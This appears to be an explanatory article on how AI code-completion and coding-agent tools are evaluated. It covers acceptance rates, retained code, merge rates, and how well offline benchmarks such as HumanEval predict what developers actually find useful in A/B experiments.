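| Language | Acceptance rate | Ratio of completed code without the feature | Ratio of completed code with it |
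|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 38% | 17% | 22% |
| Go | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Java | 32% | 33% | 38% |
| Kotlin | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| C and C++ | 18% | 16% | 22% |

C and C++ programmers accepted suggestions less than half as often as Python programmers, but their ratio of completed code rose by six percentage points, compared with five for Python. A product team that looked only at acceptance rate would have thought the C and C++ version was a relative failure. Semenkin and colleagues warn against comparing completion tools by acceptance rate alone, because it ignores the length of suggestions. Their main measure is the ratio of completed code.

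The rate also depends on who is working and when. Among Copilot users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that the hour itself mattered very little. People who usually code at weekends accept more suggestions, while people who normally work on weekdays accept fewer than usual when they occasionally work on a Saturday. A company that tried one model on a Tuesday and another on a Saturday could see a gap of about two points even if the models were identical. All of these rates are below the 27% for people who answered the survey.

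A tool can easily raise its acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half. Suppose developers accept three of every ten suggestions. If the tool shows only the first half of each and offers the second half after the developer accepts the first, they will probably accept three of ten first halves and all three second halves. The rate rises from 30% to 46% (six of 13), although the developers have accepted the same code. Ziegler and colleagues give this as a reason not to make acceptance the only criterion of quality.

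Speed affects how many suggestions developers see. JetBrains shows only about a third of the completions it generates, partly because many no longer fit what the developer has typed by the time they are ready. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports an experiment in which some users got a version that took 11.44% longer to display a suggestion. They saw 8.40% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.87% fewer. Because both numbers fell by about the same proportion, the acceptance rate would have stayed almost the same even though users accepted fewer suggestions.

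Copilot waits 200 milliseconds before showing a suggestion it has already stored, to avoid interrupting typing. Removing this delay made suggestions appear 8.90% sooner on average but didn't significantly change how many of them users accepted.

The acceptance rate also depends on how suggestions are displayed. Copilot normally shows the first part of a long suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. When the team turned this off for one group of users and kept the model the same, that group saw 6.51% fewer suggestions and accepted 10.22% fewer, which implies that the acceptance rate fell by about 4%.

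### Raising the rate by showing less

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suggestions and the developer would accept 300 of them. Version A shows them all, for a rate of 30%. Version B shows only the 100 with the highest confidence scores, and the developer accepts 60. This doubles the rate to 60%, but the developer loses 240 suggestions they would have used. The loss is greater if those suggestions were long, and they may have been, because the safest suggestions are often short, such as a closing bracket or a variable name the developer has just typed.

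Whether version B is worse depends on how much time an unwanted suggestion wastes. If an accepted suggestion saves five seconds and an unwanted one wastes one second, version A saves 800 seconds overall and version B saves 260. If an unwanted suggestion wastes three seconds, version A loses the developer 600 seconds and version B saves 180. The two versions save the same amount of time when an unwanted suggestion wastes about 1.8 seconds. The acceptance rate is 30% for A and 60% for B in both cases, so it can't show which version saves more time.

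JetBrains has run real experiments of this kind. De Moor and colleagues tested a filter, a small model that predicts whether the developer will accept a suggestion and hides it if that seems unlikely:

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Ratio of completed code | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |
| Share of suggestions cancelled | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% |

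The increases in acceptance were statistically significant, but the falls in completed code were not, because each group had only 62 to 151 users. A larger experiment, with about 1,750 Kotlin users in each group, showed the same pattern for a trigger, which decides whether to request a completion. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant.

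Filtering does benefit developers by interrupting them less, and the Java users cancelled a much smaller share of suggestions. But a company that optimised for acceptance alone would keep increasing the filtering long after it began to hurt developers more than it helped them. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites earlier work which found that optimising the acceptance rate led to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

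### Same acceptances, less code kept

A/B experiments avoid most of the problems of comparing products, because both groups use the same editor in the same week and have a similar mix of languages and working habits. Even then, an important change may not show up in the number of accepted suggestions.

In experiments reported in November 2026, the Copilot team compared its combined model for completions and edits with the two models it replaced. The team tested the new model first on its own and then with four changes to the editor. One of those changes stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and the team also tested it separately, with the new model in both groups. The table gives the differences per user, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.05.

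| Measure | New model only | New model and editor changes | Hiding ignored repeats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.73%* | +4.78% | −5.31% |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.92% | +4.43% | −1.53% |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.24%* | −10.06%* | −22.40%* |
| Characters retained at 30 seconds | −13.27%* | −3.25% | +1.41% |

The new model on its own looked fine when judged by accepted suggestions, but its users kept 13.27% fewer characters after 30 seconds and 11.56% fewer after five minutes. Dividing the change in characters kept by the change in accepted suggestions gives about 16% less remaining code per accepted suggestion. Either the suggestions were shorter or users reverted more of them, and we can't tell which from a character count. In an earlier trial with a similar drop, the team suspected that developers were accepting suggestions that started well but were incomplete,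 then rewriting or removing them.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in accepted suggestions runs from a fall of 4.6% to a rise of 10.4%, so "statistically unchanged" still allows for a moderate loss or a substantial gain.

Hiding repeated suggestions cut dismissals by more than a fifth without any change to the model, so counting every dismissal as a model error would have included some caused by the editor. The change also made suggestions take 4.27% longer to appear.

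The team tested 24 versions of the model and reported 12 measures for each experiment, so a few results would look significant by chance. A common correction for the 12 measures, which doesn't account for the 24 versions, lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The losses in retained characters and the 22.40% fall in dismissals meet this stricter threshold, but the 10.06% fall in dismissals doesn't.

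Retained characters are a useful check on acceptance, but they favor models that write longer code, even if those models aren't right more often. Three concise lines count for less than ten clumsy ones that do the same job. The Copilot team therefore checks several measures for losses and also has people try the model. These trials exposed misplaced insertions and duplicated code in two versions whose online metrics had shown no problems.

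### Hidden bugs and discarded code

A developer accepts a suggestion before running it, and can easily miss the minus sign in `return a - b` at a glance. De Moor and colleagues note that developers often accept a snippet and leave checking it until later. If they find the bug the next day, the suggestion will already have counted as a success under any measure that stops tracking the code after ten minutes. If nobody finds the bug, the suggestion counts as a success no matter how long the code is tracked.

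Some acceptances are just a way to read the code. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, followed 40,938 suggestions after users had accepted them:

| What the user did next | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half, but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% |
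| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

The module is the part of an Ansible task that names the action to perform, so a wrong module usually makes the rest wrong too. The strong acceptance rate counts only the first two rows and is 49.1% of all suggestions shown, compared with 65.9% for ordinary acceptance. Sahoo and colleagues don't know why users deleted so many accepted suggestions. One guess is that six lines of grey text are hard to read, so people accept the code to see it properly before deciding whether to keep it. Another is that users were trying out different descriptions.

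Strong acceptance is probably closer to what most people mean by "accepted", but it can exclude good suggestions. Across all the edits, users changed the module name 1,710 times, and in 346 cases they only shortened it, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`. In those cases, the model had chosen the right module and written its name in the officially recommended form.

Accidental acceptances are harder to remove. The tab key both accepts suggestions and indents code, so a developer who means to indent may accept a suggestion that appeared a moment earlier. Semenkin and colleagues added a short delay to prevent this. Users in a small Copilot survey complained of suggestions that intercepted the tab or enter key.

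A rejected suggestion may have helped. A developer who can't remember the name of a function might see it in a suggestion with the wrong arguments, press escape, and type the call correctly. The log records this as a failure, just as it does when the suggestion was perfect but the developer was busy with something else. We therefore can't tell from a low rate whether to improve the model or the timing of its suggestions.

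The average acceptance rate can also rise while the tool gets worse for some users. Suppose 90% of suggestions are in popular languages, where the rate rises from 30% to 32%, and 10% are in rarer ones, where it falls from 25% to 15%. The overall rate rises from 29.5% to 30.3%. Ziegler and colleagues recommend breaking the data down by group and holding back changes that help the average but harm a group.

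### When an agent does the work

For coding agents, researchers usually count how many pull requests the maintainers merge, because there are no inline suggestions to accept. Merging is a more considered decision than pressing tab to accept a completion, since someone has normally had time to read the code and run the tests. It also applies to a whole piece of work, so a merge rate can't be compared with an acceptance rate for completions.

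An agent's merge rate depends partly on the kind of work people give it. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average merge rates of 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude and 45% for Copilot. Documentation changes were merged more often than most other kinds of work, so an agent that people use mainly for documentation will look better than one they use for difficult bugs.

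*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,105 attempts by agents to make software run faster, found a different order. Codex, Claude Code and Jules each had 73% of their fixes merged, Copilot 50%, Cursor 42% and Devin 30%. A single project can also distort the figures. One Android project supplied 41 of the 277 fixes in its category and accepted 95% of them, compared with 47% for the rest of the category.

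Merged code may still be slow, fragile or soon replaced. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that most research on the quality of AI-written code stops before the merge, and it tracks the code afterwards. Even with longer tracking, survival is an ambiguous sign of quality, because code may last a year either because it is good or because developers are afraid to change it.

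### Who can measure it?

Acceptance data mostly belong to the companies that make the tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that logging such data requires close control over how people use the product. Outside researchers generally need to partner with a company. For example, *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 records of accepted and rejected suggestions from an unnamed company.

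*All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) describes how JetBrains collects data from people who try early versions of its editors and agree to share their usage. The editor calculates facts about each completion on the user's machine, such as how many characters the user had already typed, and sends those without the code. This protects privacy, but it means nobody, even at JetBrains, can later check whether an accepted suggestion was right. The volunteers may also differ from ordinary users, since they tend to know the editor better.

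A university group can measure acceptance by recruiting its own programmers, and Mozannar and colleagues published their web editor and data for this purpose. Such a study can also record whether the finished code works, which a company's logs usually can't, but its sample is small. JetBrains couldn't confirm a 14% fall in completed code with about 100 users per group, so a laboratory study with a few dozen people per model will detect only large differences.

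## Do offline scores predict what developers find useful?

When programmers rate pieces of code one at a time, passing the tests is the best single predictor of how useful they find the code, although they also value a lot of code that fails. It is much less certain that offline scores predict which model will do better in a live product. The most encouraging result comes from four versions of one model, but an analysis of 20 Copilot candidates found no statistically reliable link.

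### Useful code that fails its tests

Dibia and colleagues recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to judge code that five models wrote for HumanEval problems. For each problem, the programmers saw the task, its unit tests, the reference solution and one model's solution. They rated whether the two solutions did the same thing, how useful the model's solution would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct. They learned which solution was the model's only after answering the first question. The researchers excluded three people who answered very quickly and did worse than chance, which left 552 ratings of 290 model solutions.

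Usefulness correlated at 0.62 with passing the tests, 0.48 with edit similarity and 0.36 with BLEU. Only two of the 77 answers that passed (3%) scored below "somewhat useful", while 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) were at least somewhat useful.

One of the failing answers, a function for counting even and odd digits, needed only a call to `abs`, which removes the minus sign from a negative number. Pass@k gives it zero, the same score it would give gibberish.

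Ratings of usefulness correlated closely with ratings of effort (0.94). Edit similarity was used as an estimate of effort, but passing the tests correlated more strongly with effort (0.62 against 0.48). This is probably partly because correct code can look different from the reference, as `return sum((a, b))` does.

These programmers estimated the effort without editing anything, and they could see a correct solution, which a developer in an editor doesn't have. The 42% therefore probably overstates how often failing code helps in practice.

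### Combining tests and similarity

Dibia and colleagues also proposed a score that uses both kinds of evidence:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here pass is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Working code therefore always scores 1, while failing code gets its edit similarity. If the reference is `return a + b`, three possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Pass | Edit similarity | Combined score |
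|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum((a, b))` | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| `return a - b` | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| `return None` | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The combined score ranks the correct answer first, which none of the similarity scores did alone. Its correlation with usefulness was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for tests. It still scores short lines too highly: `return None` gets more than half the maximum score because it contains the word `return`. It also requires tests, so it can't be used on a dataset that has none.

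Dibia and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing a model to deploy, but suggest looking at its two parts separately to find a model's weaknesses. For example, a model with a low pass rate on recursive functions may need more training data of that kind.

The choice of problems probably made the combined score look better than it would on an ordinary sample. For the largest model, tests and similarity agreed on about 70% of HumanEval problems, meaning that the answer either passed with high similarity or failed with low similarity. The researchers wanted to study disagreements, so they took only a third of their problems from this group. In another third, the answer passed with low similarity, and in the rest it failed with high similarity. Programmers tended to rate failing answers higher when they resembled the reference, so including more such answers probably raised the 42%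 as well. The effect is weaker for the other four models, because their answers to the same problems could fall into any group.

The models date from 2022 or earlier. Today's best models solve nearly every HumanEval problem, so they would produce few failing answers to rate, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. The tasks also came with written descriptions, which developers rarely provide when they want a completion.

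### Four versions of one completion model

Wu and colleagues, who built RepoMasterEval from tested code in real projects, also used it to evaluate a completion model that ByteDance was developing. They compared the benchmark with acceptance rates for the first version and three later ones. For confidentiality, they published only the changes, which are shown here relative to version 1.0:

| Measure | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
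|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@1 | +0.8% | −8.9% | −14.8% |
| Python pass rate | −0.9% | +6.3% | +5.1% |
| Python acceptance | −0.1% | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| TypeScript pass rate | +5.2% | +5.2% | +8.1% |
| TypeScript acceptance | +1.2% | +1.7% | +3.9% |

(The paper describes these as changes from the previous version, but its own discussion of the numbers only makes sense if they are changes from version 1.0.)

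Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.96 between the RepoMasterEval pass rate and acceptance. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives a rank correlation of −0.8 between HumanEval and acceptance in both languages. Someone choosing by HumanEval would have picked version 1.1 and rejected version 1.3, which had the highest acceptance in TypeScript and nearly the highest in Python.

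Versions 1.2 and 1.3 had extra training on the company's internal code. This seems to have made them worse at short textbook problems but better at completing code in real projects. The improvement showed up on RepoMasterEval because its tasks resemble that work and the researchers used the same prompts for the benchmark as for the product.

However, a correlation of 0.96 from four versions is weak evidence. If benchmark scores and acceptance were unrelated, their rankings of four versions would still match one time in 24. Python and TypeScript aren't independent tests either, because the same three updates changed both.

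The versions also ran one after another, for about a month each, instead of side by side in an A/B experiment. Acceptance could have risen partly because users who disliked the tool stopped using it. The deployment lasted one month according to the paper's introduction but six months according to its results.

### Ten models in one editor

Code generation benchmarks other than HumanEval have also failed to match developers' choices. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor extension that shows completions from two models, one above the other in random order. Both appear at the same moment so that a faster model has no advantage, and the developer accepts one or ignores both. The paper ranks ten models using 11,604 choices from 1,642 users.

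This ranking had almost no relation to the rankings on three coding benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench), with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. It agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window. The correlation was 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 for all questions.

With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7, and even 0.62 is not quite statistically significant. The 11,604 choices also come from a small and possibly unusual fraction of the more than 4.5 million suggestions the extension served.

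Differences in task type probably explain some of the disagreement. Coding benchmarks often concentrate on algorithm design, which made up only 18% of users' work. Chi and colleagues compared how often each model beat each of the others on different kinds of work. Switching from algorithms to web interfaces and server code substantially changed 28 of the 90 win rates, while switching from Python to other languages substantially changed only six.

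A model's offline score also depends on how it is prompted. Chat models were initially poor at filling gaps in code, mostly because they repeated code or got the format wrong. They were then told to start by repeating some of the code before the gap and to finish with some of the code after it, and the repeated parts were deleted automatically. On gaps cut from HumanEval, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. An offline score obtained with one prompt may therefore poorly predict how well the model performs in a product that uses another.

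### The first wrong character

A developer reads a suggestion from the beginning, so an early mistake may matter more than a late one. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a coding assistant at the telecoms company ZTE. Its score, the common prefix length, is the number of characters that match the reference before the first difference. If the reference is `return a + b`, then `return a - b` scores 9 and `return sum((a, b))` scores 7.

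They used 10,769 completions from March and April 2025. For each day with at least 100 completions, they calculated the average of each score and the adoption rate, the share of suggestions that developers accepted with the tab key. The correlations across days were:

| Score | Correlation with daily adoption |
|---|---|
| Length of common prefix | 0.75 |
| Common prefix divided by length of reference | 0.69 |
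| ROUGE-L | 0.65 |
| Exact match | 0.65 |

The common prefix also came first in each of the two months. But the data cover at most 53 days, so the uncertainty around 0.75 extends from about 0.60 to 0.85, and the lead over exact match could be due to chance.

A day-level correlation shows that developers tended to accept more completions on days when the matches were closer. It doesn't show that the score can identify the better of two models. Suppose everyone writes repetitive code on Monday, when 60% of completions match exactly and developers accept 50% of all completions. On Tuesday they write something unusual, and the figures fall to 30% and 25%. The score and the acceptance rate fall together, although the model is the same on both days.

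The reference in this study is the text that the developer confirmed by pressing enter, so accepting a suggestion helps determine the reference. If either `return price` or `return round(price, 2)` would have been fine, whichever the developer accepts and leaves unchanged becomes an exact match. In an ordinary dataset, the reference exists before the model suggests anything, so the correlation with adoption would probably be lower.

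JetBrains used a similar idea for longer completions. The score in *Mellum* goes through a suggestion line by line and stops at the first line that doesn't closely resemble any line of the reference. If the first two lines of a four-line suggestion match and the third doesn't, the score is 2/4, even if the fourth line also matches. JetBrains compared this score and two others with human labels of usefulness, using Cohen's kappa:

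| Score | Multi-line completions | Single-line completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines before the first mismatch | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Exact match | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Exact match does nearly as well as the other scores on single lines but much worse on longer completions, which people can write in more ways. The human labels are judgements of stored examples, though, so they don't show what working developers would accept.

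The line-by-line score also penalises a model for writing too much, which some public benchmarks don't measure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B solve almost the same share of HumanEval gaps (63.7% and 63.4%), but score 0.19 and 0.54 on JetBrains' benchmark. The suspected cause is that Qwen often continues past the end of the block. RepoBench scores only the first line, so this problem doesn't affect its results. Across the 11 models that JetBrains tested, RepoBench exact-match results have a rank correlation of about −0.63 with the line-by-line score.

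That disagreement is partly due to JetBrains' choice of models. Five of the 11 are versions of its own Mellum, which it trained on gaps made with the same tool as the test gaps. JetBrains' editors also cut off suggestions that run past the current block, so users would see less of Qwen's extra code than the score reflects.

### Twenty Copilot candidates

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* provides the most detailed comparison of offline and online results, using five offline benchmarks and A/B experiments on 20 candidate models. In the first phase, the candidates predicted edits while a separate model usually handled completion, and in the second, one model did both.

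Two of the benchmarks appeared earlier: unit tests on gaps cut from HumanEval, and Simulation Tests, which compare edits with human-labelled suggestions. A third only records what kinds of suggestions a model makes and how often it makes none. A fourth has 19 cases based on earlier models' mistakes, and an LLM judge decides whether the new model repeats those mistakes.

The fifth replays recorded editing sessions, and the team designed it to predict online results. It works like this:

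1. The team collects moments from real sessions in three equal groups, according to whether the developer accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected it, or the outcome was no edit.
2. The new model responds to the same moment.
3. An LLM judge sees the new suggestion, the earlier one and the recorded outcome, and assesses whether the new suggestion deserves acceptance or rejection.
4. The main score is the number of judged acceptances divided by the number of judged rejections.

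If a developer had rejected a suggestion to rename a variable, for example, a new model would probably get a rejection for proposing the same change, but it would not get one for suggesting nothing.

The table gives some of the rank correlations between offline scores and changes in the A/B experiments.

| Offline score | Online result | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on multi-line gaps | Characters retained after 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
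| Pass rate on multi-line gaps | Characters retained after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Simulation Tests total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Replay: acceptances / rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Replay: acceptances / rejections | Characters retained after 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Past mistakes avoided | Characters retained after 30 seconds | Too few results | 0.13 |

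The pass rate is only weakly related to retained characters. This is unsurprising in the first phase, because the benchmark tested the candidate models on completion while another model supplied most of the completions that users saw.

Candidates that scored higher on Simulation Tests had more dismissals but hardly any more acceptances. They also showed more suggestions (0.52 and 0.65), so the benchmark may mostly reward a model for making suggestions often. Its total counts only the edits that a model should or could make, and a separate score measures how well the model avoids unwanted edits.

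The replay did better at predicting dismissals. Candidates with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections in the replay had fewer dismissals in both phases. The replay did not help predict how much code users kept, and in the second phase users kept less code from candidates with higher ratios.

None of these correlations was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, and each is based on only eight to ten experiments. The uncorrected 95% interval for the correlation between the replay and dismissals runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the second. The team had also used the same replay examples to calibrate the grader that trained the models, so the replay isn't fully independent of the models.

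The report's offline and online results for the final model also can't be compared directly, because they use different baselines. The offline baseline was the model's predecessor alone, while the online control group had the predecessor plus a dedicated completion model. Offline, the final model solved 82.3% of the multi-line gaps, up from 75.9% for its predecessor. Online, without changes to the editor, its users retained fewer characters than the control group, but this doesn't show that the offline score failed as a predictor. The different baselines also explain why the share of suggestions that continued the text at the cursor rose from 47% to 73% offline, while users of the released version saw 12% fewer such suggestions than the control group.

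### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies compare too few models to settle the question. If the true correlation between an offline score and an online result were 0.3, a team would need about 85 A/B experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that online evaluations are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Even Microsoft tested only 24 candidates, and it stopped four trials early.

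The models that reach an A/B experiment also have a narrow range of offline scores, because companies don't give users models that look bad offline. If an offline score has a correlation of 0.8 with online results across all models, but the scores of the models in the trials vary only a quarter as much, the correlation among those models falls to about 0.32. Copilot's weak correlations are therefore compatible with a benchmark that is good for separating poor models from good ones but not for choosing between the models that reach a trial. Including the four trials that Microsoft stopped, mostly because of clear losses, would have widened the range.

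Timing and display also affect how developers respond to completions, and a stored dataset doesn't capture either. In Copilot Arena, developers were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. In Copilot, changing only the editor cut dismissals by more than a fifth.

Developers also change their behaviour in response to the tool. De Moor and colleagues set a filter to block about 20% of requests for completions, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Users seem to have worked differently with the filter on, which led to more requests. Offline scores can't predict this effect because they are computed on a fixed set of requests.

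The studies define "useful" differently. Programmers in Dibia's study rated how useful the generated code was as a starting point, ByteDance counted acceptances, and Microsoft counted dismissals and retained characters. Mozannar and colleagues measured how much work programmers completed, and found that gaps in productivity were not proportional to gaps in the models' benchmark scores.

An offline score may work best when it penalises the mistakes that annoy users. The clearest example is *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which ranked code review tools offline against problems that experts had identified, and online by which comments developers acted on. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worth making. For F1, which also gives credit for finding more of the problems, the correlation was −0.05. Similarly, Copilot's replay was better at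 predicting which models would annoy developers than how much of each model's code developers would keep.
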